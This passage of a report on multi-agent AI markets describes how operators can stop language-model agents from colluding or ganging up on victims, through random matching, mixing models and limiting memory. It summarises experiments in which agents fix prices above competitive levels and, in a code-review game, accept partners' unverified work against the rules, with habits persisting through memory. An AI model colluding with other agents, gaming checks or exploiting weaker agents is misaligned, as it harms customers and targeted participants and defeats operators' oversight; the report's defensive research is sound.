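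In the experiment, each seller trained with one fixed rival, which was then replaced once. Sellers that met new rivals throughout training might learn to collude with any rival. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, also finds little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices. Language models pick up habits from training on much of the same text, so a new rival may be more familiar to them than it was to these sellers.

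### Language models that choose their partners

Random matching requires the operator to make the draw, because agents that choose their own partners may bring back the repeated meetings the operator wanted to avoid. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, gave a language model 50 arithmetic questions to delegate, one at a time, to either of two peers. One peer answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The model didn't know these rates but saw each peer's record before every choice.

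Choi and colleagues ran the test 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. In most runs the model settled on one peer within a few rounds, often the worse one, and used it almost exclusively. A standard algorithm designed to try less-tested options chose the better peer more reliably.

This can happen, for example, if an agent tries each peer once and then always uses the one with the better record. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better peer fails its first question and the worse one succeeds. The better peer's record then stays at zero and the other's stays above zero, so the agent never returns to the better peer.

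In further tests on shared tasks, Choi and colleagues told agents to balance trying new peers against using proven ones, but these agents often did worse than agents whose peers were chosen at random. The agents were choosing helpers rather than victims, and newer models may explore more. But an agent that explored as little as these did, and could choose whom to trade with or attack, might well keep returning to the first target that gave in.

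### Setting up the draw

Reshuffling every round gives alliances the least time to form. If agents stay together for L rounds on average, never know which round will be the last and cannot recognise each other afterwards, their effective discount factor is at most 1 − 1/L. With the payoffs used here, very patient pairs could cooperate even at L = 2. When a job takes longer than one round, the operator can reshuffle between jobs and announce in advance when each match will end. Duffy and Ochs cite an experiment by Dal Bó in which people cooperated less when they knew when a game would end than in games of the same expected length with an uncertain end. Groups of attackers may need longer than pairs to organise. In Abbink and Doğan's mobbing game, breaking groups up after two or three rounds would have interrupted many of the groups that settled on a lasting victim.

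An operator can also replace the random draw with a rotation, in which each agent meets all the others before it meets anyone again. With 20 agents, an injured partner has to wait exactly 19 rounds to retaliate. Its threat works only if δ¹⁹ ≥ 1/2, which raises the threshold for δ from 0.95 to 0.964. If the game ends after one full rotation, the injured partner cannot retaliate at all. But agents that know the schedule can work out whom they are facing even if names change, so the operator has to keep the order secret.

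Small pools are hard to protect. In a pool of four, an agent that guesses which of its peers it has met is right one time in three. Splitting a large market by region, language or time of day can unintentionally create such pools. *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), an earlier version of Sugaya and Wolitzky's paper, notes that communities may restore cooperation by dividing into smaller groups, and attackers could presumably do the same. Uneven draws have a similar effect. With the payoffs used here, Sugaya and Wolitzky can guarantee their result only if the most likely pair meets less than about 1.4 times as often as the least likely. The folk theorem, by contrast, still holds when players almost always meet the same partners. The operator should therefore count how often each pair actually meets and merge pools that are too small.

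Random matching is also less effective if agents carry a reputation, because regularly updated labels can substitute for repeated meetings, as Kandori showed. However, Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, finds that long-lived players almost never cooperate if they can edit their own records.

Agents may also try to influence the draw. Many systems pair agents in the order they join a queue, so two allies can meet by joining at the same moment. The operator can prevent this by collecting entrants for a fixed period, closing the list and only then shuffling it with a random number that no agent could have predicted. Allies can also exploit a right to refuse partners. In a pool of 20, two allies meet in any one draw with probability 1/19, or about 5 per cent. If they can refuse everyone else and enter up to ten draws, this rises to 42 per cent. Binding assignments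 remove this advantage. Where agents need a way out of bad matches, the operator can make those who refuse wait until the next round before they enter another draw.

An owner can also improve its odds by entering many agents. If one owner runs 10 of the 40 agents in the earlier example, its agents fill the other three places in a given outsider's group about once in 76 draws, compared with once in 9,139 for an owner with three agents. The operator can put agents with the same owner in different groups, but only if it knows who owns each agent.

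## Mix different models

Random matching separates allies, but it doesn't help when most of the agents run on one model and would choose the same victim anyway. An operator can address this by changing the proportions of different models in the population. Different models should be less likely to pick the same victim out of habit. They should also find it harder to predict one another, which makes an alliance harder to form and maintain. But models from different developers share many habits, and pricing experiments give conflicting results on how much mixing models disrupts an alliance.

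### When everyone rejects the same person

Suppose five companies each use an AI agent to screen the same job applicants, and each agent rejects 20 per cent of them. If the agents decide independently, the chance that all five reject a given applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. If the agents all run one model that always gives the same answer, they reject the same 20 per cent of applicants. A company cannot tell from its own records which case it is in, because its rejection rate is 20 per cent in both.

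Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for a market in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. One common worry about it is that some applicants may find themselves locked out entirely. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure this harm with a ratio. They divide the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decisions were independent:

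H = P(all k decision-makers fail the person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k),

where f₁ is the failure rate of the first decision-maker, and so on. Independent screeners have an H of 1, and the five identical ones have an H of 0.2/0.00032, or 625. Dividing by the expected share matters because bad systems fail many of the same people even when they have nothing in common.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people more often. On three datasets used in fairness research, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a base model had mixed effects, with outcomes more alike when developers trained only a simple final layer on top of the model than when they retrained all of it. Agents built on the same model can therefore behave differently, and overlapping training data can make agents from different developers behave alike.

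### How alike different models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected from random choice. Once accuracy was taken into account, models from the same developer agreed only about 2 percentage points more often. Accuracy mattered more, because accurate models from different developers also made similar mistakes.

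Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate 60 résumés, and simulated companies that each interviewed the top quarter. If 20 companies hiring for the same job all used one model, 75 per cent of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each company picked one of the 20 models at random, the figure fell to about 20 per cent, still far above the 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) expected if the companies had ranked applicants independently at random. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

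The closest evidence on who gets excluded comes from *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), in which open-weight models from ten developers chose which of two candidates to interview for a vacancy. If each model rejected half the candidates independently, at least nine of the ten would reject a given candidate about 1 per cent of the time. The base models did so in 5.6 per cent of cases. After post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and be helpful, the rate was 17.3 per cent.

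Most of the increase seems to have come from agreement about skills and qualifications, which post-trained models weighted more heavily. But exclusion also differed by age, averaging 20.1 per cent for older candidates and 14.5 per cent for younger ones with the same qualifications, and post-training had moved eight of the ten models against older candidates. The models came from ten developers and converged on the same people without access to each other's decisions, so hiding names or reshuffling partners would have made no difference.

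Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models as judges that pick the better of two replies. They calculated the correlation between judges' errors, which is 0 if two judges err independently and 1 if they always err together. Among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, it averaged 0.56. A group of n judges with an average correlation of ρ is worth about

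n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent judges, so these three were worth 3/2.12, or 1.4. Leading models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.42, and three Gemini models had one of 0.40, so changing the developer gained nothing. Leading models paired with small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07.

In the example of the five screeners, such figures could affect how often all five reject the same person. Suppose all five agents follow one common judgement for a share ρ of applicants and decide independently about the rest. Every pair of agents then has a correlation of ρ, and all five reject the same person with probability 0.2ρ + 0.00032(1 − ρ), which is 8.4 per cent if ρ is 0.42 and 1.4 per cent if ρ is 0.07. Correlation alone does not determine this probability. If each applicant instead has a personal probability of rejection that varies smoothly across the population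 (following a beta distribution), a correlation of 0.42 gives 4.3 per cent. An operator should therefore count joint rejections directly.

Similarity also varies with the task, so two models that behave differently in one system may behave alike in another. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the forecasting errors of a Claude and a Gemini model. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, although several other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another.

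Mixing models usually reduces shared error. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.91 for two estimates from the same model and 0.59 for two from different models. Even so, 30 estimates from different models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

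### Predicting an unlike model

An attack that fails unless everyone joins resembles a stag hunt, a game in which players do best if they all hunt the stag but a lone hunter gets little. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) ran a four-player version with language models in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*. Without messages, groups of four different models never cooperated, while groups of two same-family pairs cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time. This fits Aharon and colleagues' finding that models of the same family agree more often when they cannot talk.

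The contrast may not be due to mixing models. Madmoun and Lahlou repeated the game with GPT-4o and o1-preview and again found no cooperation without messages, so some models may just avoid the risk of hunting alone. Any protection from mixing also disappeared when the players could communicate. When each player sent a single word, cooperation rose to 96.7 per cent among the four different models and to 100 per cent among the pairs.

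### Sellers that differ in patience, data or size

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked which differences between sellers would break up collusion. Their model gives the same threshold for the discount factor as the four-agent market described earlier. Both sellers have to reach it, so one impatient seller is enough to end collusion. Keppo and colleagues then assumed that a seller notices a rival's price cut only with probability q. With the payoffs of 5, 3 and 1 from the earlier example, the rival's threshold becomes 1/(1 + q), which is 1/2 if the seller notices every cut and 2/3 if it notices half of them.

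To test these predictions, Keppo and colleagues used copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model. In each round the sellers set prices at the same time, after reading up to 100 rounds of their own results and their rivals' prices. They did not know how demand depended on price. The prompt gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a factor of 0. Each setting had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the joint monopoly price was about $1.92.

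| Sellers | Average price | Above $1.47 | Rounds until the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two alike, both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| One that could not see its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| Language model and a Q-learner that had stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% | Prices never settled |
| Language model and a Q-learner that was still learning | $1.58 | 8% | Prices never settled |
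| 32 billion and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% | 458 |
| Three alike | $2.00 | 36% | 208 |
| Four alike | $1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five alike | $1.51 | 3% | Prices never settled |

Unequal patience and unequal data each removed more than half of the price rise, as the theory predicted. Unequal size removed almost none of it. The larger model held its price fairly steady and the smaller one gradually learned to follow, so the pair reached nearly the same price as two equal models but took longer to get there.

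The Q-learner disrupted collusion most. Keppo and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the algorithms, since a Q-learner does not interpret a steady high price as an offer to cooperate. But each Q-learner had trained against another Q-learner and was then paired with an agent it had not trained with. Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learners stopped colluding with unfamiliar partners even when those partners used the same algorithm, so the low prices may be due more to the unfamiliar partner than to the different algorithm.

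The percentages for larger markets are too low because Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Under the same demand formula, the competitive price is about $1.37 with three sellers, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. The prices charged were about 46, 23 and 15 per cent above these levels. The three sellers' average price of $2.00 equals the joint monopoly price for a market of three. Adding sellers beyond three weakened collusion, but five sellers were still charging well above the competitive price when the runs ended.

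In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, two patient sellers charged 57 per cent above the competitive price. The markup fell to 36 per cent when the sellers differed in patience and to 42 per cent when they had unequal data, so the mismatched pairs still colluded more than the identical DeepSeek pair. Telling two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered prices much more, to 29 per cent below the competitive level.

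### Four developers in one market

Keppo and colleagues used two sizes of model from the same DeepSeek line, so they never paired language models from different developers. Lee did so in markets of four sellers with the same demand formula. The sellers exchanged no messages and ran on the cheapest current models from Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and DeepSeek, with reasoning set as low as each service allowed.

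Lee tested eleven market compositions: four with a single model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Each composition had 20 runs of 200 rounds. The table gives the average collusion index and price over the last 50 rounds. The "expected" column is the average index of the same models in their single-model markets. A run counted as settled if at least 45 of its last 50 rounds had no price change.

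| Market | Collusion index | Expected | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.72 | – | 2.29 | 19 |
| Claude | 0.79 | – | 1.91 | 19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | – | 1.51 | 14 |
| GPT | −0.15 | – | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 2.06 | 1 |
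| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 1.55 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1.41 | 5 |

The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform markets, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found no reliable effect of mixing developers in markets of two sellers. However, results varied widely between mixtures. Gemini and Claude colluded more together than either did in a uniform market, while the market with all four models ended close to the competitive price of 1.33.

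Lee attributes the high prices to what happens early in a run. Gemini opened at 3.00 every time and Claude at 2.50, both above the joint monopoly price of 2.05. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs. Even when a rival newly undercut them, they lowered their price in the next round only about one time in five. In a market with two Gemini sellers, prices started high and often stopped falling before they had dropped far. DeepSeek sellers' index rose from 0.24 in markets with only DeepSeek sellers to 0.87 alongside Gemini.

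The opening price cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek opened at 2.74 on average, higher than Claude, but prices in its own markets still fell to 1.51 because it kept undercutting for longer. An operator therefore needs to know both a model's opening price and when it stops undercutting.

Prices rarely settled in markets with GPT sellers, which kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals' while the rivals kept responding. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Mixing models made almost no difference in markets without GPT, where 50 of 60 mixed runs and 52 of 60 uniform runs settled. Unsettled prices were not necessarily competitive. In markets with only GPT sellers, the index was negative because prices had drifted far above the monopoly level.

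The statistical evidence for particular mixtures is weak. Lee compared seven mixtures with their expected values, and seven independent tests at the 5 per cent level have up to a 30 per cent chance of at least one false positive. The Holm correction guards against this by multiplying the smallest p-value by seven, the next by six, and so on. In the main permutation test, the fall in the market with all four models had a p-value of 0.017 before correction and 0.117 afterwards, and no other mixture had a lower p-value.

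Lee reports that this fall remained significant after correction in a second, rank-based test (p = 0.049). By the published figures, the rise for Gemini with Claude should also remain significant in that test, since its p-value before correction was 0.003. The best-supported results therefore point in opposite directions. The estimates can also be unstable. The index for Gemini with GPT averaged 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in ten more the next day.

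Mixing models also changed which sellers did worst. GPT sellers earned less than their partners in all three pairings, and DeepSeek sellers earned more than theirs. GPT's pricing habits made it earn less whichever model it faced, without any seller targeting it. Adding a different model to break up an alliance could similarly give the other agents an easy one to exploit.

### One seller with a no-regret strategy

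Collusion may also break down when a single participant follows a different rule. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) studies a seller that switches to a no-regret strategy. Over a long game, such a strategy earns on average at least about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged. In the paper, the strategy represents a person who sets prices by hand, but an operator could give an agent the same rule.

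In their model, N sellers have no costs and choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The AI sellers start in an equilibrium, where none can gain by changing strategy. Together they earn at most 1 unit per round, so the seller with the lowest profit earns at most c = 1/N. Since that seller cannot gain by switching, a no-regret strategy would also earn it at most c.

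This puts a limit on the rivals' prices after the switch. If their lowest price were above some level p most of the time, the seller could have charged just under p and earned nearly p in each of those rounds. Since it earns no more than c, their lowest price can exceed p in at most a share c/p of rounds. Adding this up over all prices gives

average price ≤ c + c ln(1/c) = (1 + ln N)/N.

The limit is about 0.60 with four sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100. Collina and colleagues prove that the same limit holds, up to a constant factor, when any seller whose profit is at or below the median switches. If M sellers switch, the price is at most about M/e^(M−1), whatever the others do. This upper limit is 0.74 when two sellers switch, 0.41 when three do and 0.09 when five do.

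The effect of switching one seller to a no-regret agent depends on which seller switches. Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price stays close to 1 after the most profitable seller switches, because the others keep the price high by threatening one another, and those threats do not depend on the seller that switched. The price can also stay close to 1 if the other agents know which seller has switched and agree on new strategies that take the switch into account. An operator that adds a no-regret agent should therefore not reveal which one it is.

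Some pricing strategies carry a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret, but the protection they give also depends on how many sellers use them. A seller using such a strategy could not have gained by replacing one of its prices with another every time it charged the first. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) places these strategies in a broader class of learners that cannot collude. But *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that when only the first seller in a market uses one, the next has a strong incentive to choose an algorithm that keeps prices high. That algorithm can be a fixed pattern of prices that never responds to anyone.

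### From prices to victims

A no-regret agent could weaken an alliance whose members have to pass up profitable attacks on one another. It would attack an ally whenever that was more profitable than restraint, and the others would have to punish it or give up the truce. But it would not protect the weakest seller when attacking that seller is the best move, because it would learn to do the same. The other allies might also attack the no-regret agent next.

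Mixing different models may do less to prevent targeting than to prevent price collusion, because the incentives differ. A seller that leaves a cartel gains customers immediately, so its partners need to predict its behavior for as long as the cartel lasts. An agent that leaves a successful joint attack may only lose its share of the gains. Different models might therefore struggle to agree on a first victim but easily join an attack once it has begun, as players did in Abbink and Doğan's mobbing game.

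The first visible attack may therefore influence the other agents as Gemini's opening price did. If one model attacks early and the others imitate it, a mixed population could settle on the seller that model tends to attack. No study described here has tested this with language models. Sellers can also adjust their prices a few cents at a time until they match, whereas two agents attacking different sellers have no halfway point. The collusion index doesn't answer the question either, because it doesn't measure whom the sellers harm.

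### Choosing and testing a mix

An operator should measure diversity by giving each candidate model the same saved situations and recording whom it attacks or excludes. The operator should vary the names and order independently, as in the earlier tests, so that agreement between models reflects the victims' characteristics. Counting developers is a poor way to measure diversity. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes.

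Suppose attackers can choose among four sellers. Models A and B come from different developers, but both attack the poorest seller 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. Model C attacks the richest seller 70 per cent of the time. In the table, three attackers choose their targets without seeing one another's choices.

| Attackers | All three choose the same seller |
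|---|---|
| A, A and A | 34.6% |
| A, A and B | 34.6% |
| A, B and C | 5.8% |
| Three that choose at random | 6.3% |

Adding B does not lower the rate, even though B comes from a second developer. Adding C lowers it to about chance, but A and B still choose the same seller 52 per cent of the time, so C helps little if two attackers are enough to cause the damage.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) identifies pairs of models that are unusually alike by counting how often both give the same wrong answer, then correcting for how common that answer was among the other models. An operator can apply the same method to how often two models choose the same victim. It should also keep the uncorrected figure, because if every model prefers to target the poorest seller, the correction removes the agreement that puts that seller at risk.

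The next step is to test the most promising mixtures, because Lee's results show that a mixture can behave quite differently from the average of its models. Four models can fill four places in 35 ways. Lee tested 11 of these, but none with three sellers on one model and one on another, which would show the effect of a single unusual agent. Testing all 35 would take 1,260 runs, based on the earlier estimate of 36 runs each for a useful comparison. Testing the models separately first lets the operator concentrate on a few mixtures.

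The operator can then set limits for each group of models that behave alike. If three attackers can ruin a seller, the operator could allow at most two agents from each group to meet the same seller. It should keep the groups secret, since agents in mixed populations have formed factions when they could see model labels. In an open market, where owners choose the models, the operator would need to check which model each agent runs on and refuse some entrants or assign them elsewhere.

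Models that differ from each other may also differ in capability, and some may be weaker. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the number of effectively independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the combined group's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 93.3 per cent for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. In a market, a less capable agent may be easier to exploit, so the operator should check how each model's agents fare as well as how often attacks converge.

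If only one suitable model is available, the operator can still vary its agents' goals and the information they see. Keppo and colleagues reduced collusion this way without changing the model, though GPT-5-mini's prices remained high. The operator should repeat the tests whenever a developer updates a model, since an update can change an agent's behavior even when the model's name stays the same.

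## Limit what agents remember and share

Agents that run on different models may choose different victims at first but later converge on the same one if they remember, or can look up, whom the others attacked. An operator can restrict three kinds of information about the past. Private memory is what one agent carries from round to round, such as its notes and old conversations. Shared memory is any record that several agents can read, such as a common log. Public outcomes are an event's visible effects on the market, such as a changed price or an empty warehouse.

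### What each kind of memory contributes

Private memory lets an agent return to a seller that gave in before, or retaliate for an old attack. Changing only the content of that memory can change what the agent does. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) describes an experiment in which Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reset finished pricing games to an earlier point and replaced a seller's notes with text about avoiding a price war. Prices after the change were significantly higher than at the same point in the original games.

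Agents that saw the same events can also form similar private memories. In *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), five agents running GPT-5.1 played 50 games in a row of Avalon, in which players choose teams for missions that two secret saboteurs try to ruin. The agents kept their names but got new random roles each game, so past saboteurs were no more likely than others to be saboteurs again. After each game, the agents learned everyone's role and wrote observations about one another, which they could read in later games. The two players with the most praise by game 20 received 150 places on teams in the remaining games, and the two with the least received 103.

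This result is the closest to exclusion in any of these memory experiments, but it comes from one group with fixed names. Alice was one of the two favoured players, and her name comes first alphabetically, so a tendency to choose the first name may explain part of the gap.

Through shared memory, an agent can learn about attacks it did not witness, then join an attack or check that its allies did their part. Agents can learn some of the same things from public outcomes, even after the operator has deleted everything else. In an auction trial, Cahyono wiped the sellers' memories and chat, but the sellers read the public record of trades and matched the last price. The trial shows how wiped agents can pick up an old pattern, though this one was hardly harmful because most of the auctions were already close to the competitive price.

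### Agents that stopped checking each other's work

Cahyono's main experiment tested what happens when an operator erases memory after agents have begun to collude. It used a game that Shi, Zhang and Yang introduced in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). In each episode, two agents called Alice and Bob each check a different Python function for bugs. They exchange messages about their work, and then each accepts or rejects the other's result. An agent earns 10 points if it judges its partner's work correctly, and another 10 if its partner judges its work correctly.

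The rules allow an agent to accept only if it has read the complete log of its partner's tool calls. These logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters, but the agents have only two rounds of messages of 200 characters each. An agent that follows the rules must therefore always reject, although accepting usually earns more. Shi and colleagues counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted, and found collusion in 94 per cent of runs across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to collude, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

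Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had both accepted in two episodes, then saved their history. There were 15 saved histories for each of three models, GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono then ran the game onward from these histories, changing one thing in each run and usually continuing for five episodes. There were 1,325 runs in total, including controls. The table gives the share of the continued episodes that were collusive.

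| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty for accepting without the log, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
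| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude in ten episodes. The reward was therefore necessary to start the collusion, but the agents' memories were enough to sustain it. When one part of the memory was deleted, some collusion remained in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the chat, while DeepSeek kept colluding whichever part was missing.

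How the habit began also mattered for Gemini. Pairs that had openly agreed to accept summaries still colluded in 96 per cent of episodes without the chat, compared with 22 per cent for the other pairs. Copies of the agreement probably remained elsewhere, for instance in the reasons for later verdicts, so an operator that deletes a suspicious conversation may miss them.

Cahyono saved only pairs that started colluding within ten episodes, which partly explains the high rates. The rates also depend on the task. In a small trial with database questions and five GPT-6-Luna histories, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to one episode in 25.

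These agents also didn't show much loyalty to each other. In another trial, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received the full log, and their partner would lose 10 points if they truthfully answered "no". All 60 answers from colluding agents were truthful. The agents seem to have learned that a summary is good enough evidence, which is less serious than remembering a plan to harm someone.

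### Replacing a partner and repairing the cause

To replace one member of a pair, Cahyono wiped its memory but kept its name. After the reward stopped, the agent with the wiped memory never accepted unverified work, so no episode was collusive. But the agent that kept its memory still accepted it in 73 per cent of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent for DeepSeek and 56 per cent for Gemini. Telling the GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

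When the reward continued, collusion usually returned. Cahyono also tested newcomers that ran on a different model, and compared each pair with a pair of new agents.

| Agent that kept its memory | Newcomer | Runs in which collusion re-formed within five episodes | The same models, both agents new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | 12 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
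| GPT-6-Luna | Gemini | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | GPT-6-Luna | 14 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| DeepSeek | Gemini | 15 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Gemini | Gemini | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Gemini | GPT-6-Luna | 7 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Gemini | DeepSeek | 15 of 15 | 9 of 15 |

Across the six mixed pairings, collusion returned in 69 of 90 runs with one experienced agent and in 38 of 90 with none. The language models had learned something they could apply to any rival, whereas Eschenbaum and colleagues' Q-learning sellers had each adapted to one. Random matching may keep an alliance from forming, but re-matching agents that have already learned to collude could spread collusion for as long as it is profitable. Cahyono tested only pairs, so nobody knows how fast it would spread in a larger pool.

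Fixing the cause worked better than replacing agents. Cahyono told the agents that complete logs would now fit into their messages, then planted faults in Bob's work for three episodes. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases for GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek, and in two of 45 for Gemini, even though her memory was intact. The cause was easy to find because it was built into the game. In a market, the equivalent fix might be to limit how much one seller can lose in a round, so that sellers no longer profit from joining an attack.

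### Full resets and short windows

A full reset is the only change to memory that ended collusion in all three models, but it does not stop agents from learning to collude again. When the reward stayed in place, wiped DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within five episodes, while most GPT-6-Luna and Gemini pairs did not. The operator should measure how fast its own agents relearn collusion before deciding how often to reset them. It should also reset them all at once, because an agent that keeps its memory can help the others start colluding again. The reset has to cover notes, saved files and old messages as well as the conversation.

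Idowu and colleagues suggest a narrower sanction, in which agents caught colluding lose access to shared memory. Judging from Cahyono's results, this might work on GPT-6-Luna, which depended on its chat, but have no effect on DeepSeek.

A gentler option is a sliding window, where each agent remembers only its most recent episodes. Cahyono tried this with five GPT-6-Luna histories after stopping the reward without telling the agents. With full memory, the agents colluded in 18 of the first 25 episodes and 18 of the next 25. With a window of five episodes, they colluded in six of the first 25 and none of the next 25. With a window of two, they did not collude in any of 25 episodes, even though the window initially still contained an episode in which both agents had accepted.

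Collusion faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and the unrewarded episodes did not sustain it. This is encouraging if the operator has already removed the reward, but if attacks are still rewarded, each success adds a new example to memory.

In theory, one round of memory can be enough to hold an alliance together. In the earlier example, each of the three allies earns 3 units a round if loyal, 5 by cheating and 1 under punishment. Suppose each ally leaves the others alone if all three did so last round, and otherwise attacks. After one betrayal, each round's attacks trigger the next round's, so the punishment never ends. The alliance can therefore hold if the discount factor is at least 1/2, the same threshold as with unlimited memory.

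Limiting agents to a short history may even make them more reliable allies. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models in four cooperation games, played by groups of two or three agents for up to 500 rounds. It varied how many past rounds the agents could read, from none to 80. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 47 per cent of the time with no history, 92 per cent with two rounds and 21 per cent with 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and in the other ten cooperation stayed at 95 per cent or above.

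Cutting allied attackers' memory from 80 rounds to two could therefore strengthen their truce, while cutting it to zero would more likely weaken it. An operator that wants agents to have short memories should test several lengths.

Liu and colleagues also paired agents that remembered two rounds with agents that remembered 80, which they called "grudge-holders". In a game about trust, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the long memory cooperated 28 percentage points less often than its partner. Replacing 78 of the 80 rounds with invented records of cooperation restored much of its cooperation, so the content of the memory was responsible for the drop. As histories grew longer, the agents' reasoning contained fewer words about trust and mutual benefit but no more words such as "betray", so "grudge" may be too strong a term. The agents also had no third party to attack, so these results don't show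 whether a long memory would make them pursue one victim.

### Common logs, gossip and delayed reports

Without a common log, agents know only what happened to them. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this affects cooperation in a game where an agent can give another a benefit b at a cost c to itself, and no pair meets twice. If only the two agents involved see what happened, self-interested agents never help. If recipients report publicly on how others treated them, helping can be sustained if the discount factor is at least c/b, which is 0.4 for a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5.

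Language models' behaviour matched the theory only partly. Without public reports, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, but GPT-4o mini helped 36 per cent of the time. When Zhu and colleagues let agents post judgements of one another, the group identified persistent defectors and gradually shut them out. Such reports are useful when they are fair, but they would also let agents converge on a victim that had done nothing wrong. Removing them takes away this way of targeting agents, but also the group's way of identifying defectors.

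Agents that can send private messages may rebuild a common log among themselves. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes agents that decide after each interaction whether to gossip about the other party and, if so, to whom. A rule against common logs therefore also needs to limit messages about third parties and cover outside services that collect data from several agents. Keppo and colleagues, who found that sellers colluded less when one of them could not see its rival's prices, point to the Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage over the use of competitors' non-public data in pricing software.

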